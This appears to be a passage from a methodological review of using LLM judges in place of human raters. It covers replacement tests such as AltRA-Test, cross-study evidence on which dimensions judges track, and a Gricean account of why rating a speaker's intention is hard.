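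In the human panels, two of the three pairs of labels differ on reply 2, and two of the three differ on reply 4. The observed disagreement is therefore 4 of the 12 pairs within replies, or 0.333. With six yeses and six noes overall, 36 of the 66 possible pairs differ, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.545. The human α is 1 − 0.333/0.545, or 0.389.

The mixed panels also have 4 disagreeing pairs out of 12, because the judge's ratings make reply 2 unanimous but split reply 3. But there are now eight yeses and four noes, so only 32 of the 66 possible pairs of ratings differ. The chance disagreement falls to 0.485 and α to 0.313. With more yeses, the panels would be expected to agree more often by chance, so the same observed disagreement gives a lower α.

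Adding the margin of 0.1 × 0.611 = 0.061 to the change in α of −0.076 gives −0.015, so the judge fails on this draw. It increased the disagreement by 12.5%. With so few items, a single label can reverse the result. If the judge had labelled reply 3 "no", α would have risen to 0.69.

### How much worse than a person the judge may be

The 10% applies to the whole panel's disagreement, so the judge can disagree with people by more than that. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the judge. If the judge and people use each label about equally often, a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement means the judge disagrees with a person 15% more than two people disagree with each other. For example, when the human α is 0.60, the judge's agreement with one person can be as low as 0.54.

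In a panel of ten, only a fifth of the pairs include the judge, so the same judge would change α much less than in a smaller panel. Omar and colleagues therefore shrink the margin in proportion to the panel size. When they compared panels of three and ten on six datasets, 49 of 55 verdicts matched.

The test breaks down when people barely agree with each other. A judge that labels at random agrees with people only by chance, so substituting it for one person in each panel of three cuts α to about a third of its human value. If the human α is 0.50, the drop is 0.33, far more than the margin of 0.05, but if the human α is 0.10, the drop is only 0.067, which is within the margin of 0.09. With an unlimited number of items, a random judge would pass whenever the human α was below about 0.13.

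Sampling error makes passing somewhat harder. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when the human α was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when α was below 0.05. They advise using the test only when the human α is at least 0.2, which leaves a reasonable safety margin. Below that level, improving the rubric or the raters' training makes more sense than looking for a replacement.

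### AltRA-Test in simulations and on real data

Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who sometimes give a wrong label, so the researchers knew whether each judge was more accurate than the annotators. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the more accurate judges passed the test, as did about 1% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges still passed. With yes-or-no labels and 200 items, only 82% of them passed.

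In simulations, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than the alt-test or a one-sided Statistical Turing Test did at the same false acceptance rate. Its advantage was largest when there were few items. The researchers chose the 10% margin using the same simulations, which might favour AltRA-Test, but it also did well when they changed how the labels and errors were distributed.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model can process every medium, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, 71 pairs passed (35%). When they counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, 95 passed (47%).

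Part of that increase is probably luck, because the researchers picked the best method using the same items they tested it on. The most successful single method, a majority vote of three prompts, gave 83 passes. The totals also include five datasets with a human α below 0.2, where a pass means little by the researchers' own advice.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every text model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or the intensity of loneliness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra and the small open model Gemma-3-12B each passed on 8 of 17. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panels agreed better than the all-human ones.

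For judges that passed with 300 items, Omar and colleagues looked for the smallest number of items that would have been enough to pass. They averaged this number for each model, and the median across models was 111. This median supports their advice to use at least 100 items, but it excludes judges that failed with 300 and might have passed with more.

The test's verdicts could be checked against correct answers on only one dataset, which contained images of animals and vehicles. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The result is impressive, but people agreed very well on these images (α = 0.88), and a rating of intentionality may not be correct or incorrect in the way that a label for an image of a cat is.

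On nine datasets that also met the alt-test's requirements, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Similar numbers of judges passed each test, 44 for AltRA-Test and 42 for the alt-test, but they were often different judges. On irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. On the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test. Without correct labels, it is impossible to tell which test was right. A report that a judge "passed" should therefore name the test and the margin, and a judge that passes both tests is a safer choice.

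### Placing the judge among the human raters

*Judge's Verdict* compares the judge with people more directly. Three experts and 54 judges scored 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. The 36 judges that met the correlation cut-off of 0.80 went on to a second test, which calculates the judge's κ with each expert and averages the three values. It then measures how far this average lies from the κ values between the experts themselves:

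z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the three κ values between pairs of experts. *Judge's Verdict* calls a judge human-like if z is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.818 but failed because its κ of 0.728 gave a z of −1.55.

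This is easy to calculate and interpret, but a standard deviation based on three values is a poor basis for comparison. If the κ values between people are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a κ of 0.78 has a z of about −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a worse judge with a κ of 0.73 has a z of about −0.9 and passes. A panel whose members differ more in reliability makes the test easier to pass. Rating more items doesn't solve this, because σ_human measures differences between people, not uncertainty about the judge.

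The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The average κ between the experts was 0.801, but a judge with a κ of 0.780 had a z-score of almost zero. *Judge's Verdict* describes a human average that varies with the judge in the group, yet its formula calculates that average from the experts' ratings alone. If μ_human were 0.801 for every judge, several judges that the paper calls human-like would probably not qualify.

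The paper leaves open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties on which people reasonably disagree. Noise in the human ratings could produce the pattern by itself. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.64, a judge's ratings can correlate with either person's at no more than 0.80. A high z is therefore no reason to reject a judge when the researcher wants one answer per item. The researcher could tell the two explanations apart by asking experts to review the items on which one person disagrees with both the judge and the majority.

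### Wrong constructs and shared biases

All these tests use the human ratings as the standard, so they can't show that the raters measured the right thing. A model trained to imitate SummEval's crowdworkers could pass a test against their ratings and still fail to predict the experts' scores.

The tests can't detect a bias that people and the judge share. If both give longer replies too much credit, replacing a person with the judge doesn't lower agreement. Omar and colleagues simulated shared errors by giving every item a tempting wrong label. AltRA-Test still accepted all the judges that were more accurate than the people and only 2% of the less accurate ones, but the accepted judges still chose the tempting label when they erred. When only the people had this bias, the test accepted just 91% of the more accurate judges, because a judge that avoids a common human error agrees less with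 people.

A judge can also pass more easily when the human annotators are unreliable. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately recruit such annotators to make a judge look good, and that their test can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. When agreement is low, they also ask for more items and a margin of 0.1 or less.

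Even with good annotators, passing such a test shows only that the judge can replace one person. Researchers often use judges to replace a whole panel, whose average is more reliable than one person's ratings. Averaging also cancels some of the panel members' individual biases, but a judge that favours one chatbot's style does so on every item and can still pass the test.

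## Which dimensions judges track: results across studies

Whether an LLM judge can replace a human rater depends more on the task than on the model, so it helps to know in advance which dimensions judges can handle. A common rule of thumb is that judges fail where people disagree. If that is true, the 0.34 for intentionality may only mean that people also find intentions hard to rate, and researchers could predict a judge's performance by measuring how well people agree with each other.

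Agreement between LLM judges and human raters varies enough to need explaining. Across 13 medical studies, correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. On JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues used in 2024, no model was best across all properties, though those models are now old.

Noise in human ratings limits how highly any judge can correlate with them, so some link between human-human agreement and judge-human agreement is inevitable. The rule is more interesting if judges still do badly on contested dimensions after a correction for noise, and do well wherever people agree.

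### Evidence for the rule

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, studied whether judges favour their own writing. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored the 5,364 answers on six dimensions. The same nine models then acted as judges. They were run in November 2024 and ranged from Claude v2 to GPT-4o, so their correlations are weak evidence about current models, but the differences between dimensions are still informative.

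The judges' correlations with people (Spearman's ρ) were highest on the dimensions with the highest human agreement. They exceeded 0.4 for completeness and helpfulness. A second team of more expert annotators also rated 210 of the answers, which gives a human benchmark:

| Dimension | All three raters gave the same score | Krippendorff's α | ρ between the two human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
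| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The second team would have looked like a terrible judge of conciseness. But all three original raters gave the same conciseness score 88% of the time, and α is low mainly because the scores were lopsided. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also attribute the judges' low correlations partly to this imbalance. The judges therefore did worst where the answers barely differed in quality, which the rule of thumb doesn't quite predict.

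Noise in the ratings could also produce much of the pattern. If α is treated as the reliability of one rating, a judge's correlation with the mean of three ratings can be at most 0.85 for completeness and 0.59 for conciseness. A judge with a true correlation of 0.50 on both dimensions would then have an observed correlation of 0.43 for completeness and 0.29 for conciseness.

In *SocialPersona*, where three annotators rated 30 personalised chatbot replies, the two kinds of agreement fall together:

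| Dimension | α between people | ρ for GPT-5.5 | ρ for Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.5, corrected for human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Coverage of the user's interests | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Noise explains very little of the gap between fluency and coverage, which is 0.18 before the correction and 0.16 after it. The paper suggests that the correlations of 0.52 to 0.58 are a plausible upper bound for automatic ratings of coverage, but its own α implies a ceiling of about 0.92, which leaves plenty of room for a better judge.

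However, 30 replies are too few to establish the order of the three dimensions. GPT-5.5's correlations for fluency and coverage differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, and three dimensions would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. The second judge adds little confirmation because its correlations use the same human ratings. The correlations are probably also too high, because *SocialPersona* chose ten replies that GPT-5.5 had scored low, ten in the middle and ten high, which gives a wider spread than a random sample would.

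*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample. Language models solved text-based puzzles similar to escape rooms, and a judge scored attempts that didn't immediately succeed. On 296 attempts, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at r = 0.64 for groundedness (whether the model's reasoning justified its action), 0.62 for elaboration, and 0.41 for originality. If the attempts are independent, the gap between elaboration and originality is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

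Park and colleagues say the figure is lower because originality is subjective. This is plausible, but they don't report how well their two annotators agreed with each other. The result would support the rule only if those annotators had agreed less about originality than about the other two dimensions.

### Evidence against the rule

The clearest counterexample is *StoryMI*, in which Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counselling dialogues in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 dialogues, 20 from each of six models, and two LLM judges scored them with the same rubrics.

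The experts agreed best on adherence, meaning how well the dialogue followed the method. Their quadratic-weighted κ was 0.79, compared with 0.51 across all dimensions. The judges did poorly on it:

| Dimension | r for GPT-5-Nano | r for GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Psychological depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
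| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The 95% interval around GLM-5's correlation for adherence runs from about −0.01 to 0.34. Noise in the expert ratings can't explain such a low figure, because with a κ of 0.79 the ceiling for the mean of two experts is about 0.94. Both judges tracked progress much better, although the experts agreed less about it. The gap between progress and adherence is 2.7 standard errors for GPT-5-Nano and 3.3 for GLM-5, treating the correlations as independent. (Elsewhere in the paper, Meng and colleagues give slightly different correlations, with adherence below 0.10.)

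Bunched scores don't explain the gap either, at least for GPT-5-Nano's dialogues, which GLM-5 gave an average of 4.94 out of 5 for both adherence and progress. The high adherence score is odd because the method recommends that more than 70% of a counsellor's questions be open, and only about 7% were in these dialogues. The dialogues did meet two other guidelines, on the depth of the counsellor's reflections and the ratio of reflections to questions.

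GPT-5-Nano is a small model, and some of the dialogues it rated were its own. It scored those dialogues lower than GLM-5 did on five of the six dimensions, so self-preference is not an obvious cause of the low correlations.

Two datasets in the study by Omar and colleagues that introduced AltRA-Test are also exceptions to the rule. When they replaced one person in each three-person panel with an LLM judge, agreement (α) on the intensity of loneliness in a text fell from 0.90 to between 0.18 and 0.61, depending on the judge. For persuasiveness, it fell from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18.

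These figures are not the judges' own agreement with people, because one of the three pairs in each mixed panel is still human with human. If judges and people use each score about equally often, then

α_mixed = (α_people + 2 × α_judge) / 3

where α_judge is the agreement between the judge and one person. Solving for α_judge gives about 0.47 for the best judge of loneliness, compared with 0.90 between people. The best judges of persuasiveness reached only about 0.12. These were two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, and they did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

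Some of the judges did worse than random labels would. Random labels would leave about a third of the human α, or 0.30 for loneliness and 0.10 for persuasiveness. Three judges fell below that level on loneliness, and all three Gemini models did on persuasiveness. Random labels would rarely do so badly, so these judges probably scored at a different level from people, for example by rating most texts as lonelier than the annotators did.

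This makes the loneliness result weaker evidence than the adherence result, where the correlation itself was low. The judges were clearly unfit to replace an annotator of loneliness, but if they were just too strict or too lenient, their correlations with people could have been much higher than their α.

### Eleven datasets compared

The same calculation allows a broader test of the rule. Omar and colleagues give results for eleven text datasets with the same prompting method and 300 items each. The judge columns are estimates from the formula above:

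| What people rated | People with each other (α) | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a person | GPT-5.6 Terra with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Strength of preference between replies | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
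| Moral judgment of anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Severity of abuse | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stars in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Nine of the eleven datasets follow the rule closely; the exceptions are loneliness and persuasiveness. The rank correlation between the human column and the judge column is 0.76 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Without the two exceptions, both correlations would be above 0.9, but dropping exceptions after seeing them proves little. With only eleven datasets, even the 0.76 has an interval from about 0.2 to 0.95.

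Omar and colleagues conclude that human agreement doesn't determine whether a judge passes their test. This fits the pattern in the table, because the test compares the judge with people on the same task. Most of the judges did about as well as people on irony, even though people agreed little with each other. On the quality of image captions, the human α was 0.87 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's estimated agreement with a person was 0.84, yet no judge passed with the standard prompt.

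LLM judges tend to agree less with people on tasks where people disagree with each other, but they don't consistently fall further short of a human annotator on those tasks. Gemini matched or exceeded the agreement between people on most of the contested datasets and fell furthest behind on loneliness, where people agreed best.

### Dimensions close to intention

Irony is a useful comparison for intentionality because an ironic speaker means something other than the literal words. In EPIC, an irony dataset, five to eight people labelled each text as ironic or not. Swapping in an LLM judge left α between 0.19 and 0.24 for eight of the eleven models, about the same as the 0.20 between people. With the other three, all small models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B), α fell to roughly zero.

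These eight models are about as good at recognising irony as one more annotator would be, but that is a low standard. It also gives some perspective on the 0.34 for intentionality. If two people's labels correlate at 0.20, and a judge's labels correlate at 0.20 with each person's, then the judge's expected correlation with the average of five people is

0.20 × √[5 / (1 + 4 × 0.20)] = 0.33

If about five people rated the DailyDialog samples, and they disagreed as much as people do about irony, a sixth person would typically agree with them about as well as Claude did (0.34).

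Judges do better on the intentions behind scientific citations. In *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash decided whether a sentence cites earlier work to support a claim, contrast with it, or merely mention it. The judge saw the sentence, its neighbours, the section heading and the paper's title. Its κ with the majority label of three human annotators was 0.60.

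Liu and colleagues also compared this judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 57,958 sentences written by people. The two agreed on 72.6% of labels (κ = 0.52). On sentences written by language models, κ was 0.45. Most of the disagreement (92%) was about whether a citation was neutral. One judge chose "supporting" and the other "contrasting" in only 2% to 9% of cases. The judges therefore usually agree on which way an author leans but are less consistent about whether the author leans at all.

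This task is easier than rating intentionality in conversation. There are only three possible purposes, and academic authors often signal them with words such as "however" or "in line with", while a person who declines an invitation by mentioning an early start gives no such signal.

The near-zero correlations for empathy in the counselling study are weak evidence of whether a judge can recognise a cold or dismissive reply, because so many scores were at the top of the scale. The two judges gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues average scores of 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5, and the experts gave averages of 4.97 and 4.95 to the dialogues of two other models, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. The correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 for empathy in *Enjoy Your Talk* are no more informative, since the annotators could see the judge's scores, and neither study is a reliable guide to the typical correlation for empathy.

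Weak agreement on surprise in fiction is harder to dismiss. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human and LLM ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models on 11 dimensions. Neither the human readers nor the judge knew who had written each story. For the stories by people, Kendall's τ-b between the judge and human readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

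Kendall's τ is usually lower than Pearson's r for the same data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others. If scores are normally distributed with no ties, r = sin(πτ/2), which converts 0.31 to about 0.47 and 0.23 to about 0.35. The judge therefore tracked creativity about as well as Claude tracked intentionality. The 0.01 for surprise remains near zero after conversion.

The tight clustering of the judge's scores doesn't explain why it tracked human ratings of surprise less well than those of elaboration. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of about 0.6 for the judge's surprise scores and 0.4 for its elaboration scores, so the elaboration scores were more tightly clustered. Its usefulness scores had by far the widest spread, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, but didn't correlate significantly with human scores.

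The judge gave all 100 stories by language models a perfect 5 on six dimensions, including originality and creativity, so its scores for these stories were useless for comparison. Human readers gave the same stories averages of 3.18 for originality and 3.27 for creativity. Tutone and colleagues found that people rated the two sets of stories about equally on most dimensions.

### Which patterns hold within a single study

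Comparing a correlation from one study with a correlation from another mixes up differences in scale, coefficient, raters and spread. Comparisons within a study avoid much of this, because the same people and the same judge rated the same texts on every dimension:

| Texts | Number | Better tracked | Worse tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at puzzles | 296 | Groundedness (r = 0.64), elaboration (0.62) | Originality (0.41) |
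| Stories by people | 100 | Elaboration (τ = 0.31) | Surprise (0.01) |
| Counselling dialogues, judged by GLM-5 | 120 | Progress (r = 0.54), depth (0.31) | Adherence (0.17), empathy (0.03) |
| Personalised replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | 30 | Fluency (ρ = 0.76) | Coverage (0.58) |

LLM judges agreed with human ratings more on elaboration than on originality in one study, and more on elaboration than on surprise in another, even though the studies used very different texts. Meng and colleagues propose that judges are good at rating observable properties, such as whether a conversation moves forward, and poor at rating subtler ones, such as whether it sounds authentic. Most of the table fits this description. Surprise, for example, is harder to observe in a text than detail because it depends on what the reader expected.

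The distinction between observable and subtle dimensions doesn't explain every result. Coherence should be among the more observable qualities of a dialogue, but both judges' correlations for it were 0.13 or lower. Coverage requires little more than checking a reply against a list of the user's interests, yet it did worse than fluency. It is also easy to call a dimension observable once the results are known, so a fair test would have people sort the dimensions into observable and subtle ones before anyone ran a judge.

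A dimension's name doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will agree with human raters. On coherence, Narayanan's largest judge correlated at 0.57 with experts and at 0.03 with crowdworkers rating the same news summaries, and the two judges of counselling dialogues correlated at 0.10 and 0.13 with their experts. A researcher therefore can't assume that a coherence figure from someone else's validation will carry over.

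Agreement among human raters is a better guide to how well a judge will do, but only when it is low. Unreliable human ratings limit a judge's correlation with them, whatever the scale or sample. When people agree well, the judge may do very well, as with restaurant reviews, or barely better than chance, as with adherence in counselling. A low correlation, such as the 0.34 for intentionality, therefore can't show that the human raters disagreed, since they may have agreed as well as the two counselling experts did.

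## Why a speaker's intention is hard to judge

The 0.34 for intentionality may partly reflect a small sample and noise in the human ratings, but intentions are also hard to rate. A rater can judge a reply's fluency from its words alone, but to judge how well it conveys its purpose, the rater first has to work out what that purpose is, and speakers often leave it unsaid.

### Speaker meaning and implicature

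In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argued that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have some effect on an audience, and intend this to happen through the audience recognising that intention. In one of his examples, someone shows Mr X either a photograph or a drawing of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, so showing it to him doesn't mean anything in this sense. The drawing informs him only if he realises that someone drew it to tell him something.

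Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. Suppose a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has said only that a garage exists. But the answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks so. Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature. It depends on assuming that speakers cooperate by following certain maxims, which are to give enough information, tell the truth, be relevant and be clear. When a reply seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

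The same words can therefore serve quite different purposes. Suppose someone asks, "Are you singing tonight?" and the answer is "I've lost my voice."

- At a karaoke bar, from a guest who is slightly hoarse and would prefer to stay at the table, this is a polite refusal.
- From someone who has been shouting at a football match on television for an hour, it is a joke, because both people know that it is false.
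- From a soloist to the conductor before a concert, it is a plain report. The soloist would like to sing, and the conductor needs a replacement.

Grice listed what a listener needs to work out an implicature: the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both people have all of this and know that they do. An LLM judge gets the words and the written part of the context in its prompt, and it has learned a great deal of background knowledge in training. But neither the judge nor a human rater reading the transcript has information about what the two people know about each other, unless it comes up in the conversation.

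Even a listener who has all the relevant information may not be able to settle on one interpretation of what a speaker meant. Grice pointed out that several explanations may account for a reply as cooperative, and that the list of explanations can be open-ended. In such cases, what the speaker implies is itself indeterminate.

### What the text leaves out

Agreement could be low because the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the speaker's intention. Researchers can test this by asking speakers what they meant and comparing their answers with those of readers.

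Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted earlier. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing without sarcasm. A linguist removed those with unclear explanations, and the final collection had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. Three other people then labelled each tweet in part of the collection. Their majority vote missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets it marked as sarcastic were not meant that way. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, with κ between 0.36 and 0.39.

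In one example, a person thanked someone for being so entertaining at a book signing and added that there would be plenty of time to read on the flight. According to the explanation, the writer at the signing had accused this person of lying about having a plane to catch. A reader who didn't know about the accusation would have little reason to doubt the thanks.

Authors' labels for their own tweets can also be wrong. Grice noted that when people explain afterwards what they meant, they are occasionally deciding how to take the words rather than remembering. Asking for an explanation and a rewrite makes careless labels less likely, but an author could still invent a sarcastic reading later. The tweets also appeared without the surrounding conversation, whereas raters of a DailyDialog reply can read the earlier turns.

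Text also leaves out tone of voice, whose importance varies. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, compared text, sound and images as input for detecting sarcasm in English and Chinese clips. When they trained a classifier on features from each, sound was the most useful single source in both languages. But in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), a classifier for the same English clips did slightly better with text than with sound. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 67.5% with sound, 69.1% with text and 70.8% with both.

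Missing tone of voice is an especially weak explanation for the 0.34. DailyDialog consists of written conversations, so no tone was lost in transcription, and their writers had to put anything a reader needed into the words.

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or chose "neutral". Six people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Three of the six people shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the author on at least two of these. Both people and models had low agreement with the authors' labels, with κ between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion.

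| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of the emotions a labeller marked that the author had also marked, and recall is the share of the author's marked emotions that the labeller found. The models had much higher recall than people did, and no lower precision. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do better. People similar to the author did slightly better than dissimilar people, which suggests that a shared background helps readers infer some of what a post leaves out.

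This result complicates the usual way of validating a judge. If the people's labels had been the human reference, every emotion a model recognised and the people missed would have counted as the model's error. Low agreement with a panel about someone's inner state therefore doesn't show that the judge understands that person less well than the panel does. However, emotions differ from intentions, since an author may feel something without trying to convey it.

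Missing information also affects a judge's agreement with a panel less directly than its agreement with the speaker. Suppose the panel's ratings and the judge's scores each correlate at 0.58 with the ratings the speakers would give. If the panel and the judge make unrelated errors, they correlate with each other at 0.58², or about 0.34. But both read the same words and would probably fill many gaps in the same way. For example, if both take the thanks at the book signing literally, they agree with each other but misread the speaker. Shared errors like this would raise their correlation without bringing the judge any closer to the speaker.

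High agreement between people who saw only the text would count against this explanation. If several people independently infer the same intention from a transcript, it contains enough information for a person to do so, and a judge's failure to infer that intention must have another cause. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* doesn't report this agreement between people for the 50 samples.

If the raters saw replies written by a language model, there may have been no intention to recover. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that only a speaker's intentions can determine how to interpret an expression on a particular occasion, and that language models have no such intentions. Raters can leave this question open and judge what a person who gave the reply would mean by it. But this is not the same as judging what the author meant, and no author can confirm whether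 the raters are right.

### When a judge rewards literal wording

A judge might also have all the information it needs and still score mainly the literal meaning of the words. *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated* notes that some people's whole sense of humour consists of ignoring implicatures, for example by answering "Can you pass the salt?" with "Yes." A judge that compared only literal meanings would find nothing wrong with that answer.

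*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* provides the clearest examples. The study used 712 excerpts from eight interviews with mathematics teachers. Five language models each wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged these interpretations using ready-made criteria from an Amazon evaluation service, such as faithfulness and correctness. Four trained people rated a sample of 60 interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three people rating each one.

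The researchers looked closely at the interpretations on which people and the judge differed most. The table gives the average of the three human ratings and the judge's faithfulness score, both out of 5:

| Speaker's words | Interpretation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| A remark that the system "gave me a negative, and then some support" | The system's unreliability was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 |
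| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

In the first case, the judge's explanation was that the interpretation added information that was "not explicitly stated". The interviewer indeed never says "I am astonished", but the task asked for information that was not explicitly stated. In the last case, the judge accepted an interpretation that mentioned the right topic, although people found little support for it.

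These cases show that a judge can penalise a correct inference, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose them because the disagreement was large, and don't report how many of the 60 interpretations followed the same pattern.

The correlations in the study add little evidence because each is based on only five data points, the average scores of the five models. The judge's faithfulness score correlated at 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy (p = 0.74) and at 0.60 with ratings of nuance (p = 0.28), neither significant. Faithfulness and correctness both correlated at 0.90 with human ratings of coherence (p = 0.04). But five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, and ten of those would give a correlation at least that far from zero, so an exact test gives p = 0.08.

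The judge's coherence score best matched human ratings of accuracy and nuance (0.63 and 0.67), which the paper treats as a sign that the score is useful for comparing models. But the judge gave a perfect coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people rated, so the score could hardly distinguish good interpretations from bad ones.

The judge may have rated literally because of the definition it used, not because the model tends to be literal. Amazon defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information, while the human raters scored how well an interpretation captured the speaker's intended meaning. A careful person using Amazon's definition might also have marked down "astonished". The researchers could attribute this to the model only if it still penalised such inferences when given the human raters' rubric.

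### One word for several questions

People and a judge can disagree because they are answering different questions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case from a multi-agent AI system. The researchers wanted to count the false claims that agents made, but the judge looked for any statement that was incompatible with the facts. When one agent reported another's mistake, the judge counted the report as a hallucination. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way. The extra false alarms were also related to the difference between systems that the study was testing, so they biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it.

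Intentionality is even more open to interpretation than hallucination. Gandhi and colleagues say they based their four dimensions on Grice's principles, but intentionality is not among his maxims. Information completeness resembles his maxim about giving enough information, and style overlaps somewhat with his maxim about clarity. Intentionality could refer to relevance, speaker meaning in general or something else, so raters can't work out from the reference to Grice what deserves a 5.

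For example, suppose the real answer to "Are you singing tonight?" was "I've lost my voice", meant as a refusal. One rater scores whether a new reply has the same purpose as the real one, and another scores whether it has any clear purpose:

| New reply | Same purpose as the real reply | Clear purpose of its own |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I can't wait." | 1 | 5 |
| "I'd rather just listen." | 5 | 5 |
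| "Well, my throat, you know…" | 4 | 2 |
| "Singing is a popular hobby." | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of scores are reasonable, but they correlate at only 0.25.

The raters of the 50 samples may not have simply scored whether the purposes matched. Gandhi and colleagues describe semantic similarity as whether a reply "captures the same meaning and intent" as the real one, and Claude's correlation with people on that dimension was above 0.5. If intentionality had also meant having the same intent as the real reply, the two dimensions would have overlapped heavily and probably had similar correlations. The gap may be due to chance, since there were only 50 items. But it would also make sense if the raters were judging something they couldn't determine from the real reply, such as whether a speaker would plausibly have that purpose at all. The judge would then have had to infer the purpose itself instead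 of comparing two texts.

Researchers can easily test whether differing definitions cause the weak agreement by giving people and the judge the same detailed rubric with examples. If the correlation stays low, the wording was not the main problem. For example, the two judges of counselling dialogues had the same rubrics as the experts, but their scores for how well a dialogue followed the method barely correlated with the experts' scores.

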